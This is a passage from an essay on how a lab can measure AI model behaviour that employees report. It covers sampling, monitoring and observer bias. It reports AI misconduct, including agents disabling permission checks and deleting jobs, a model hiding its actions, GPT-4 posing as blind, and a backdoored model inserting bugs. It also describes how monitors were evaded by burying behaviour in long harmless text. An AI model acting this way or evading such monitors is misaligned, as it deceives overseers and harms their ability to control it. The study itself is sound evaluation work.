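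Unlike a field biologist, the lab can also run an event again. It can restore the conversation as it stood just after the third question and ask for a new reply. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the replies will vary. Suppose the lab does this 20 times and gets a closing summary in 14 of them (again, invented figures). This would show that the original reply was not a fluke, at least in that conversation. The lab could also delete an instruction and try again, which comes close to the controlled studies that Bernstein wanted. It cannot simply replay the rest of the session, because the user's later messages responded to the original reply and may make no sense after a different one. The 20 reruns are also evidence about only one conversation, so they cannot replace reports from separate occasions.

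A rerun is faithful only if the lab uses the same snapshot of the model and restores everything the model had to work with. Models are harder to study than animals in this respect, because a developer may replace a snapshot within days, whereas a researcher can observe the same baboon the next week. Users usually do not see the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer or application places before the conversation. Some systems also carry memory between sessions, such as a note that the user likes short answers. An employee whose model had stored that note might complain of abrupt endings that no colleague could reproduce.

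Even the most diligent primatologists who contributed to Whiten and Byrne's survey could say almost nothing about how an animal had acquired its tactic. The lab can learn more about how a model came to behave as it did by reading the stored note and the system prompt, if somebody saved them at the time.

### A short report form

The lab could put all this into a form that takes a couple of minutes to fill in. The form begins with one line for what happened ("after my third question, it answered, summed up the whole conversation and wished me luck") and another for the observer's interpretation ("it seemed to want to leave"). The table shows the remaining fields, with invented entries.

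| Field | Example entry | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Version 14, not just the model's public name | Colleagues need the same version to rerun the session |
| Settings | Standard system prompt, memory on, no tools; full text attached | An instruction or a stored preference could explain the ending |
| Transcript | The whole session, with the reply marked | Readers can check the description and see what led up to the reply |
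| Time of writing | Four minutes after the reply | A later account may owe more to memory, or to what colleagues have said since |
| What the observer expected | "I had two more questions. A colleague had told me this version was abrupt." | It records what the user still wanted, and whether the observer was already looking for the behaviour |
| What would have counted as the opposite | "It answers the third question and leaves it to me to go on or stop." | It tells colleagues what evidence against the remark would look like |

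Software can record the snapshot, settings, transcript and time when the employee presses a button, whereas a long form would put people off reporting anything but the most dramatic cases. An automatic record of the snapshot would also have made it easy to catch the misattributed quotation in the Mythos Preview card.

Only the employee can say what they expected to see. If Fossey had noted that she used fake nests herself, readers could have taken that into account from the start. If an employee admits to having heard that a version is abrupt, the lab can still use the transcript and give less weight to the employee's judgement of it.

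The field for the opposite will probably be the hardest to fill in. Sándor and Miklósi's checklist for reports of rare animal behaviour includes a related item, an estimate of how often similar actions occur anyway. Whiten and Byrne had the same worry about Fossey's gorilla, which may always have built six nests. Suppose the model in the imaginary lab ends a fifth of its replies with a summary, wherever they fall in a conversation. About a fifth of its answers to third questions would then end that way too, and the employee who thought the model wanted to leave would have noticed a formatting habit. A colleague could discover this only by also looking at third questions that the model answered without a summary, and at summaries in places where nobody could mistake them for a goodbye.

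## Which behaviour gets reported, and how to estimate how common it is

Even if employees filled in the report form perfectly, the lab would learn only about the sessions they chose to report, and those choices have little to do with how often a behaviour occurs. Most people would tell their colleagues about a model that deleted someone else's files or made an unexpectedly good joke, but when a model says "good luck" before they have finished asking questions, most people just type the next one. Reports therefore make striking behaviour look more common, relative to dull behaviour, than it is, even if the dull behaviour wastes more time overall.

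How a company handles reports can add to this. In an April 2026 update on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that staff discuss strange behaviour on the company's Slack, and that it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. That is a sensible use of investigators' time, but an employee who expects nothing to come of a complaint about endings may not bother to write one.

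Some employees also use the model far more than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lab has 200 employees and 20 of them account for half of its 20,000 sessions. Those 20 see the model's habits more often, so they may well write most of the reports. If they are mostly engineers who leave the model to work on code for hours, the lab will get many reports about subagents and very few about how personal conversations end.

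Employees also use a model differently from the public. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal use may be less diverse and less adversarial than its other sources of evidence. In one exercise, it trained a model that would put bugs into code only after working with the same memory file across several contexts. The company's alignment audit missed this model. Anthropic says its employees' current use would not have triggered the behaviour either, though a new tool could change that. A behaviour that never occurs in internal use can therefore still appear soon after release.

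### Following a chosen subject

Field biologists have the same problem with their notes. Jeanne Altmann, who studied baboons, used the name ad libitum sampling in *Observational Study of Behavior* (1974) for the common practice of writing down whatever is easiest to see or seems most interesting. She pointed out that people who count such notes assume, usually without saying so, that an observer is as likely to record grooming as fighting, and a female as a male. Neither assumption is safe, because a fight between two males is hard to miss.

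Even the decision to stop watching can distort the record. Altmann and her husband Stuart found a midday peak in the social behaviour of baboons, and suspected that their breaks might explain it. They were more likely to take a break when nothing interesting was happening, so their midday records probably overrepresented social behaviour.

Altmann's main alternative was focal-animal sampling. The observer chooses an animal, follows it for a set period, and records every occurrence of the behaviours under study and how long the animal was in view. Observers can choose the animal and the starting time at random, so that neither depends on what the animals are doing.

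The company's chat channel and the lab's 300 reports are both examples of ad libitum sampling. To use the focal method, the lab could choose 30 employees at random, pick a random day for each, and read in full every session they had with the model that day. Readers would record the sessions that ended normally as carefully as the ones that ended too soon. They would also note any sessions the company's systems had failed to save, which correspond to the time when an animal is out of view.

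Following people in this way shows things that isolated sessions don't, such as whether someone who keeps getting abrupt endings starts to ask all their questions at once. But it gives a less precise estimate of the rate, because sessions from one person tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sessions per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's sessions are. With ten sessions from each of 30 employees and a *ρ* of 0.1, the lab's 300 sessions would estimate the rate only as precisely as about 158 independent ones. If the lab mainly wants the rate, it should draw individual sessions at random.

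The lab could instead correct its reports, for instance by dividing each team's complaints by its number of sessions. This adjusts only for how much each team used the model, and assumes that all teams are equally ready to complain. Altmann considered a similar correction by primatologists who had measured how often each monkey was visible and scaled up the counts for those that were often hidden. She argued that this could make the bias worse, because an animal's visibility can depend on what it is doing. A low-ranking male might mate only out of sight, while a long chase would bring even a shy animal into view.

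Altmann still valued ad libitum notes as illustrations, as a source of ideas for systematic work, and as a way observers often catch rare but important events.

### What drug regulators do with incomplete reports

Regulators have long relied on such reports to learn about the harms of medicines already on the market. In spontaneous reporting, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient decides whether to tell the authorities, and usually doesn't. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 systematic review compared spontaneous reports with the reactions that monitoring in hospitals and general practices had found or led researchers to expect. It estimated under-reporting at 94%, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

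Even for the worst reactions, the share that doctors report varies widely. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and only 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Because the share can differ this much, no standard factor can convert a count of reports into the true number.

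Asking people how reliably they report does not solve the problem. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals. Of the 77 who had reported a reaction, 51% said they always did so when they became aware of one, while 78% of the 55 who had never reported any said they would have if they had noticed one. If the imaginary lab asked its employees the same question, the most confident answers might come from people who had never noticed anything.

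Regulators keep using spontaneous reports because they can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials may not show, as *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* explains. They need a way to pick out the reports that deserve attention without knowing how many patients had a reaction and didn't report it. One common tool is the reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of reactions reported for one drug with the mix reported for others. The imaginary lab can use it to compare two models. Suppose it has also kept 500 reports about its previous model, 20 of them about early endings.

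| | Reports of early endings | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 270 |
| Old model | 20 | 480 |

For the new model, the odds that a report concerns early endings are 30 to 270, or 0.111. For the old model they are 20 to 480, or 0.042, which gives a reporting odds ratio of 2.7. To find the 95% interval, the lab takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/270 + 1/20 + 1/480), and converts back, which gives 1.5 to 4.8. Regulators often treat a drug and a reaction as worth a closer look when the lower end of this interval is above 1 and there are at least a few cases, and the lab's result would meet both criteria.

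The lab's ratio compares shares of employee complaints, so it does not mean that the new model winds down 2.7 times as often. Altmann drew the same distinction for animals. An observer with a fair sample of aggressive acts can say that males' aggression takes the form of hitting more often than females' does, but to say that males hit more often than females, the observer also has to know how long they watched each sex.

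The ratio can therefore change without any change in how the model ends conversations. Suppose the new model ends conversations early exactly as often as the old one, but writes more clearly and refuses fewer requests, so staff file 450 fewer complaints about other things. With those complaints included, the lab would have had 30 reports of early endings and 720 others, and the ratio would have been exactly 1.

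The interval also assumes that the reports are independent. If one engineer had filed 14 of the 30, counting those 14 as a single complaint would lower the ratio to 1.5, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.9. The lab could then no longer rule out that the two models get the same mix of complaints.

Even so, a ratio of 2.7 is a good reason to investigate, and the lab can calculate it with almost no effort from reports it already has. If the lab calculates the ratio for 40 kinds of complaint, it should expect about one to pass the test by chance, so it needs a further step before telling anyone that the model has changed.

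### Reading a random sample

That further step is to read a random sample of 300 sessions. Readers find the behaviour in 30 of them, which gives an estimated rate of 10%, whereas the reports alone would suggest 0.15%. The 95% interval is about 7% to 14%, so the behaviour probably occurred in 1,400 to 2,800 of the 20,000 sessions.

The lab can now work out how much its employees leave unreported. Thirty reports for roughly 2,000 cases would mean that employees reported about 1.5% of them. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of comparison for two eye medicines, between spontaneously reported reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold and reactions found by an active surveillance study per 10,000 doses used. The lab's 1.5% applies to one behaviour in one company, and it would be wrong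 to use it to scale up complaints about deleted files, which people are much more likely to report.

A random sample of 300 sessions can represent 20,000 because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many sessions the lab reads, and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they make up. A random sample of 300 from two million sessions would give nearly the same interval. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,200 sessions, and that much reading is hard to justify for a complaint about manners.

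The people reading the 300 sessions can also note which ones gave the model a chance to wind down early. Suppose only 120 were real conversations with several questions, and all 30 cases were among them. The rate in such conversations would be 25%, with an interval of about 18% to 33%, compared with 10% across all 300 sessions. Both rates are correct, and the lab should publish both, because someone who uses the model for long discussions will want the higher one.

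The 10% is also a share of sessions, so a session in which the model said goodbye five times counts once. Altmann called this one-zero sampling and noted that a score of one may stand for a single occurrence or many. If the lab wants to know how often a user encounters the behaviour in an hour of conversation, its readers have to count every occurrence.

A random sample can also put an upper limit on how common a behaviour is when the sample contains no cases of it. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives the 95% upper limit that statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if the readers find no case of the model insulting a user in 300 sessions, the lab can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. There could still be up to 200 insults in the 20,000 sessions.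 To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the lab would need 30,000 sessions without a case, which is more than it has.

A few hundred randomly chosen transcripts are of little use for studying rare and serious behaviour, and one employee's report may be worth more than all of them. A random sample works best for common, mild behaviour that people seldom bother to report, such as winding down early.

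### What automated monitoring can count

A model can read 30,000 sessions in a reasonable time, which people can't do by hand. Anthropic runs two automated monitors on its employees' use, one that reads only the model's output and one that also reads the prompts. Further filters discard common false alarms, and researchers review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Because Anthropic knows how much the monitors have read, it can state how often a behaviour occurs, or at least an upper limit, which it couldn't do from complaints.

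The denominator still leaves out some internal use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors covered that summer. One monitor read every completion with extended thinking (the model's written reasoning before it answers) from the most common agent software. Another monitor, which also read prompts, covered 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

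These priorities make sense for catching sabotage, but an ordinary conversation about someone's essay would probably fall into the group with 0.02% coverage. If the imaginary lab sampled whole sessions at that rate, it would read four of its 20,000. Even if the model wound down early in 10% of sessions, there would be about a two in three chance that none of those four included an example.

An estimated rate can also be too low because the denominator includes transcripts in which the behaviour could not have occurred. While investigating four cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Only a model with internet access could have caused an incident of this kind, so 9.2 million is a better denominator than 481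 million, and it gives a rate about 50 times higher. Even that rate may be too low, since a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the model could reach it. An earlier, narrower search had also missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

Within the traffic they cover, monitors find the kinds of behaviour their developers built them to find. Anthropic's April update mentions two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but later filters kept them from reaching a researcher, probably because those filters focus on the most dangerous misbehaviour.

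In the same update, Anthropic published tests of how much its monitors catch. In most of the tests, the monitors flagged between about 70% and 100% of the bad behaviour they were shown, but they did much worse in two cases. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get round the monitors, and their best strategy escaped detection almost every time. On one hard set of examples, detection fell from 87% to 32% when the testers buried the bad behaviour between two very long stretches of harmless text, although Anthropic considers this less like its real monitoring, which reads each transcript many times. The monitors also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of completions, almost all of those flags must be about something else, so a count of flags, like a count of complaints, doesn't show how common the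 behaviour is.

The lab can correct for both kinds of error if it knows how often each occurs. Suppose it builds a monitor for early winding down and tests it on the 300 sessions that people have already read. The monitor flags 24 of the 30 real cases, or 80%, and wrongly flags 27 of the other 270, or 10%. If it then flags a share *f* of the sessions with a later snapshot, the estimated true rate is (*f* − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10). If *f* rises from 17% to 24%, the estimated true rate doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the share of sessions flagged has grown by less than half.

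This calculation depends on the error rates staying the same, and they may not if the new snapshot says goodbye in a way that is new to the monitor. The 80% is also uncertain because it comes from only 30 cases, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The lab would need people to read a few more random sessions for each new snapshot. Anthropic has made a similar check on the models that monitor training and score its automated audit. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and saw few important cases that the models had missed. They had chosen a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not rely on those models' scores.

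According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI had run its monitor for five months on tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and it had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none in real use reached the highest level. The match with employee reports is good evidence that the monitor detects what employees notice, but weaker evidence that it detects everything, because both are likely to catch the most blatant cases and could miss subtle ones.

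Employees can still notice behaviour that monitoring does not cover. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an agent with an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging the AI use of the employee who set the task. The agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

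### The cost of reading colleagues' sessions

Unlike staff reports, a random sample includes conversations that people have not chosen to show to colleagues. A sample of 300 sessions may include a question about a medical test, a draft complaint about a manager, or an engineer's repeated attempts to understand something everyone assumes the engineer knows.

The lab can reduce the intrusion without giving up the sample. It can announce the study in advance, say what the readers will look for, and promise that managers will not see any individual's results. Readers can come from another team and work from transcripts without names, although a colleague may still recognise someone from the content. To check for early winding down, they might need only the last few exchanges of each conversation, after software has removed personal details. Employers in many countries also have legal duties when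 they monitor staff. In the European Union, for instance, an employer cannot usually rely on employees' consent to justify monitoring, because employees find it hard to refuse their employer.

Employees should nevertheless be able to withhold a session, although this makes the estimate less certain by an amount the lab can calculate. Suppose people withhold 60 of the 300 sessions, and readers find early winding down in 24 of the remaining 240. The rate among those 240 is still 10%, but the rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the withheld sessions contained the behaviour, to 28%, if all of them did. The true rate is probably nearer 8%, but people are most likely to withhold personal conversations, and an early goodbye may be more common in those than in sessions about code. The lab should at least publish how many sessions people withheld.

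Employees who know that colleagues may read their sessions can also take their private questions elsewhere. The sample would then accurately show how employees use the model at work, but it would miss many of the conversations in which an abrupt ending matters most. Automated monitoring is somewhat less embarrassing for employees because a model does most of the reading, but it runs continuously and covers far more of what they write.

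## How expectation and shared opinion bias observers

Random sampling determines which sessions the lab's readers look at, but those readers may still see what they expect to see. Researchers in psychology, animal behaviour and medicine have measured this bias, usually by misleading some observers or withholding facts from them.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to read, spell, do arithmetic and tell the date, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled a panel of 13 experts, who found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

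In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst, Stumpf's assistant, described the tests that explained the horse's success. He began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to read a number from a card, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests if nobody present did. For addition, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

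Pfungst then used large blinders to find out how the answer reached the horse. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten, who did not know he was giving it. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

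Von Osten believed that his horse Hans could hear questions that people spoke only in their minds, and he had figures to support this. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance with ear-muffs, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated these tests and got correct answers even with the "sound" blocked. Von Osten had presumably got the results he predicted because he knew what to expect in each test and the horse was watching him. Even careful counts can support a false theory if the person counting also influences the subject.

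### Observers with false information

In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 students five rats each, all of the same strain. They told six students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The supposedly bright rats did better. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes another version, in which students trained rats to press a lever. Every group that believed its rats were bright got better results than the groups that believed theirs were dull.

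The students may have scored the rats too generously, or they may have changed how the rats behaved. Rosenthal favoured the second explanation. In Utne Reader's *Great Expectations*, he says the students handled "bright" rats more warmly, like pets. The maze experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the same student handled and scored each rat.

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) used video, which an observer cannot influence. They showed veterinary students the same recordings twice, slightly altering one copy so that nobody would recognise it. They gave true information with one copy and false information with the other. The students recorded a higher ratio of friendly to hostile contacts among pigs they believed came from sociable stock. They scored cattle as panting harder when they thought the day was 5 °C warmer than it was. They also saw more positive and fewer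 negative emotions in hens they believed lived on an organic farm. The size of this last bias was related to each student's existing opinion of organic farming, so a false label may affect people differently depending on their prior opinions.

Observers can bias a count by choosing what to count, even though counting seems safer than scoring emotions. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, emailed students a text suggesting that some pigeons were either starving or overfed. The 81 students then watched the same one-minute video of about 200 pigeons, and each picked two birds and counted their pecks. Students who said they expected hungry birds recorded 11.4 pecks a minute, and those who expected well-fed birds recorded about 7.3. A random sample of birds from the video averaged 1.3. About a third of the randomly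 chosen birds never fed, compared with a tenth of those the students picked, so both groups had mostly watched birds that were eating.

The link between expectation and count is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Twenty-four students said they expected the opposite of what their email had suggested. When Keaney and colleagues grouped the students by the email they received rather than by what they said they expected, the difference fell to 1.6 pecks a minute and could easily have been due to chance. They also seem to have asked students what they expected only after the counting, so some may have "expected" hungry pigeons because they had just watched two pigeons eat.

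The lab's report form has the same fault, since employees record what they expected only after seeing the model's reply. The lab could instead ask them, in one line at the start of a session, what they expect.

### Two assessors for the same patient

Some medical trials have two people judge each patient's outcome, one who knows which treatment the patient received and one who doesn't. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as how well a patient was functioning. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its odds ratio by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 57%. Results varied widely between trials, and in some, the assessors who knew the treatment judged it less favourably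 than those who didn't.

This bias came from misclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial, and the two kinds of assessor mostly agreed. To see how so few errors can matter, suppose the imaginary lab reads 300 sessions with its new model and 300 with its old one, and each model winds down early in 30. A reader who knows which model is which, and has heard that the new one is abrupt, wrongly records nine of the new model's ordinary endings as early and nine of the old model's early endings as ordinary. That is 18 errors in 600 sessions, or 3%. The count is now 39 against 21, an odds ratio of 2.0 with an interval of 1.1 to 3.5. The lab would report a difference between two models that wind down early equally often, even though its reader agreed with a blinded colleague 97% of the time.

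Hróbjartsson's group found a larger average exaggeration, 68%, in 16 trials that used subjective rating scales, though the interval ran from 14% to 230%. Objective outcomes seem to be much less affected. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that blinding the assessors made almost no difference when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled. Many of these pooled comparisons were between separate blinded and unblinded trials, which may also differ in other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates evidence from such comparisons as low-certainty and evidence from comparing two assessors within one trial as moderate-certainty. The lab therefore has less reason to worry about a reader who counts the word "goblin" than about one who decides whether a conversation ended too soon.

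Employees who judge their own conversations are like patients in a trial as well as assessors, because they report their own experience. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a finding that patients who know their treatment exaggerate its effect by 0.56 standard deviations when they report their own symptoms, compared with 0.23 for unblinded assessors using rating scales. The lab can reduce the assessor's bias by giving the transcript to a blinded reader, but only the employee can report feeling that the conversation was cut short.

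### Apes, anecdotes and AI scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming repeats the mistakes psychologists made when they tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A model is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

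Washoe, a chimpanzee and the best known of the signing apes, was raised almost as her trainers' child and learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words. Her trainers hadn't worked out how often two signs would fit the scene by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who was enthusiastic at first, videotaped every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but only repeated a demand for an orange. The videos showed the trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

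Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and the use of words such as "pretend" that imply the model has a mind. They also think that a small, close-knit group of researchers who worry about dangerous AI will tend to see it. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. In the story, the model passed itself off as a blind person. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

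The paper makes a slip of the same kind when it describes von Osten as cueing Hans by breathing out. Pfungst had tested the questioner's breathing and found that it made no difference.

A co-author of several of the criticised studies accepted much of the argument. He agreed that researchers need controls when they claim that a model is likely to misbehave, but said that some of the studies had a different aim. If a developer claims that a model always follows its rules, one real counterexample refutes the claim, however artificial the scenario. A single case can also prove that a model has an ability if the behaviour is too complicated to be luck. Summerfield and colleagues had answered a similar objection by imagining a tennis player who calls a good serve out. We can't tell whether the player is cheating or mistaken until we know whether it keeps happening. This is a good answer to claims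 about tendencies, but it doesn't answer the point that one counterexample can refute a claim about what a model always does.

The two sides disagree more sharply about language. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that "pretending" makes sense for a system that can play any number of roles and has no identity of its own behind them. Their critics reply that deceiving someone means trying to make them believe what you don't believe yourself, so any definition of deception has to mention beliefs. They add that users mostly meet one role, the default assistant, and that its apparent beliefs and aims matter for safety whatever lies behind them. The critics are right that a ban on such words would make the research hard to describe. But researchers still need evidence that a model had the correct information before they say it "deceived" someone, since it may have made a mistake.

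The complaint that evidence for scheming comes mostly from contrived scenarios is now weaker. In 2026, Anthropic reported incidents in which early versions of Mythos Preview seemed to hide what they had done, and some of these occurred during ordinary internal use. The complaint about anecdotes still applies fully to the remark about early endings, which is of interest only as a claim about what the model tends to do.

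### How one person's phrase becomes everyone's

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on ant research, lists four conditions that make observations prone to bias: a poorly defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, a subjective judgement, and an observer with an interest in the result. A casual remark that a model is abrupt usually meets at least three of these conditions.

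Employees can have expectations of a model before they first use it. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in test scores. Staff who heard something similar when they got access, or who knew of the 24-hour check beforehand, would have been ready to notice brilliance or recklessness, and perhaps less ready to notice a dull habit.

Staff also have a stake in how the model is judged. People who trained it may want it to do well, and someone who argued against releasing it may be looking for faults. The lab can't assume that these biases cancel out, because one group may be larger or post more often.

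Chat channels then spread particular opinions. Suppose an engineer in the imaginary lab posts "it always has to have the last word", and the post becomes popular. Of the 30 reports about early endings, 10 date from the five weeks before the post and 20 from the two weeks after it (invented figures). Some colleagues may have started to watch for endings. Others may have reported cases they would once have ignored, or used the engineer's phrase for something different, such as a refusal to continue. Anyone whose conversations ended well may have decided not to contradict the post.

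The 20 later reports are therefore much weaker evidence than 20 independent ones. Suppose each report, taken alone, is twice as likely if the model has the habit as if it doesn't. Twenty independent reports would multiply the odds that the model has the habit by 2²⁰, or about a million. But if the post would have led those 20 people to complain whether or not the model has the habit, their reports leave the odds unchanged.

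Real reports fall somewhere between these extremes. The earlier adjustment for sessions from the same person gives a rough estimate of how many independent reports they equal, with *ρ* now measuring how alike the reports are. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 20 reports count as about 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as slightly less than two. Nobody knows *ρ* for a chat channel, but unless it is very small, collecting more reports after a popular post soon stops helping.

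The transcripts attached to those 20 reports keep more of their value as evidence. If the transcripts are authentic and a blinded reader agrees with the label, they show 20 early endings, whatever led people to send them in. They can't show whether 20 people would have noticed the early endings unprompted.

The lab can check what the post changed by comparing random sessions from before and after it. In this example, complaints rose from two a week to ten. If the behaviour appeared in 10% of the sampled sessions both before and after the post, only the reporting changed. If the behaviour became more common, the model may still be the same, because the post may have changed how employees talk to it.

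### The user's part in the behaviour

A model bases each reply on the whole conversation, which gives it far more to respond to than Hans had. An employee who expects an abrupt ending may write shorter messages, ask fewer follow-up questions, or raise the subject of endings, as the user did in the transcript Anthropic printed. Any of these could cause the ending they expected.

People respond to an observer's expectations too. In another experiment from 1963, Rosenthal and Fode had students collect ratings of photographs on a scale from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Students who had heard that earlier ratings averaged +5 collected an average of 4.05, while those who had heard −5 collected −0.95.

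*Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* describes a similar problem with the handlers of detection dogs. A handler who knows where the target is may linger there, and the dog can pick up on this. Letting the dog off its lead reduces the handler's influence but doesn't remove it. A chat model has no equivalent of working off the lead because, as Summerfield and colleagues point out, it does nothing until someone prompts it. The prompt may suggest the behaviour that a researcher hopes to see arise by itself.

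Blinded readers can't correct for this, because the early goodbye they mark really is in the transcript. The lab would also have to vary what the users expect. Suppose it tells a random half of a group of volunteers that the model tends to end conversations early, and tells the others nothing about endings. All of them use the same snapshot, and each half produces 400 conversations. Two sets of readers then each judge all 800 conversations, and only one set has heard the claim. The table gives invented results for the share of conversations that readers marked as winding down early.

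| | Users who had heard nothing | Users who had heard the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who had heard nothing | 10% | 16% |
| Readers who had heard the claim | 14% | 20% |

The users' expectations add 6 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 11 if the conversations are independent. The readers' expectations add another 4 points, although both sets of readers judged the same text. A staff report written after a popular post corresponds to the bottom right cell, because the same person has heard the claim, held the conversation and judged it.

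The 4 points are error, and the 6 points are real behaviour, since the model did end more of those conversations early. It may do so again after release if the public hears that it is abrupt. But the lab should report the 6 points as the model's response to users who expect an early ending, not as its behaviour with all users.

An experiment like this has to mislead some volunteers, or at least tell them something the lab hasn't established. The lab would need to explain this to them afterwards and could not use the same people for a second round.

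### Hiding the model's identity

The easiest remedy is to warn employees about bias, but people tend to think such warnings apply to somebody else. *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias* (Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues, 2016) surveyed specialists in animal behaviour at a congress, before and after a talk and workshop on the subject. The specialists considered judgements of emotion and personality, the nearest equivalent to remarks about a model's character, especially prone to bias. They also thought bias had affected their own results less than their colleagues'.

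Before the workshop, they rated blinding the people who record the data as the most effective remedy, but biologists seldom use it. One review found some form of blinding in only 6.3% of animal behaviour studies, according to *Research Methods for the Analysis of Visual Emotion Cues in Animals*.

To blind its employees, the lab could give the old and new models the same neutral name and have software randomly choose which one answers each new conversation. Employees then couldn't save the new model for their hardest questions, and enthusiasts and sceptics would each use both models about equally. They might all still expect the new model to be abrupt, but they wouldn't know which conversations were with it. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably remove the bias afterwards, so the lab has to arrange the blinding in advance.

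Employees may recognise a model even when its name is hidden, by its speed, its prose or its ability to solve a problem the old one couldn't. The model may also state its name. Few engineers would risk being randomly assigned the weaker model for a job that takes all day. Blinding is more practical in a limited trial of ordinary conversations, and such a trial suits a question about how conversations end.

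Imperfect blinding can mislead people who treat it as complete. Before Pfungst got his large blinders, von Osten had supplied some that were too small. In 39 of 108 tests with these, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as tests in which Hans could not see. That would have put Hans's accuracy without sight at about 53%, and anyone reading the result would have concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner.

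The lab can check its blinding by asking employees to guess which of two models they had. If 100 people each have one conversation with a randomly chosen model and can't tell which it is, the number of correct guesses will usually fall between 40 and 60. Suppose 70 are right. If a share *k* of them could tell and the rest guessed at random, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.7, so about 40% could tell.

Observers who correctly guess which model they are using may do so for different reasons. One person might recognise the new model's prose in its second reply, in which case the blinding has failed. Another might guess "new" only because the conversation stopped suddenly. That person is reacting to the behaviour under study, and will be wrong whenever the old model stops suddenly too. The lab should therefore ask for a guess and a reason after the first few replies, and again at the end. The early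 question might make people think about the model's identity when they otherwise wouldn't, so the lab could ask it of only half of them.

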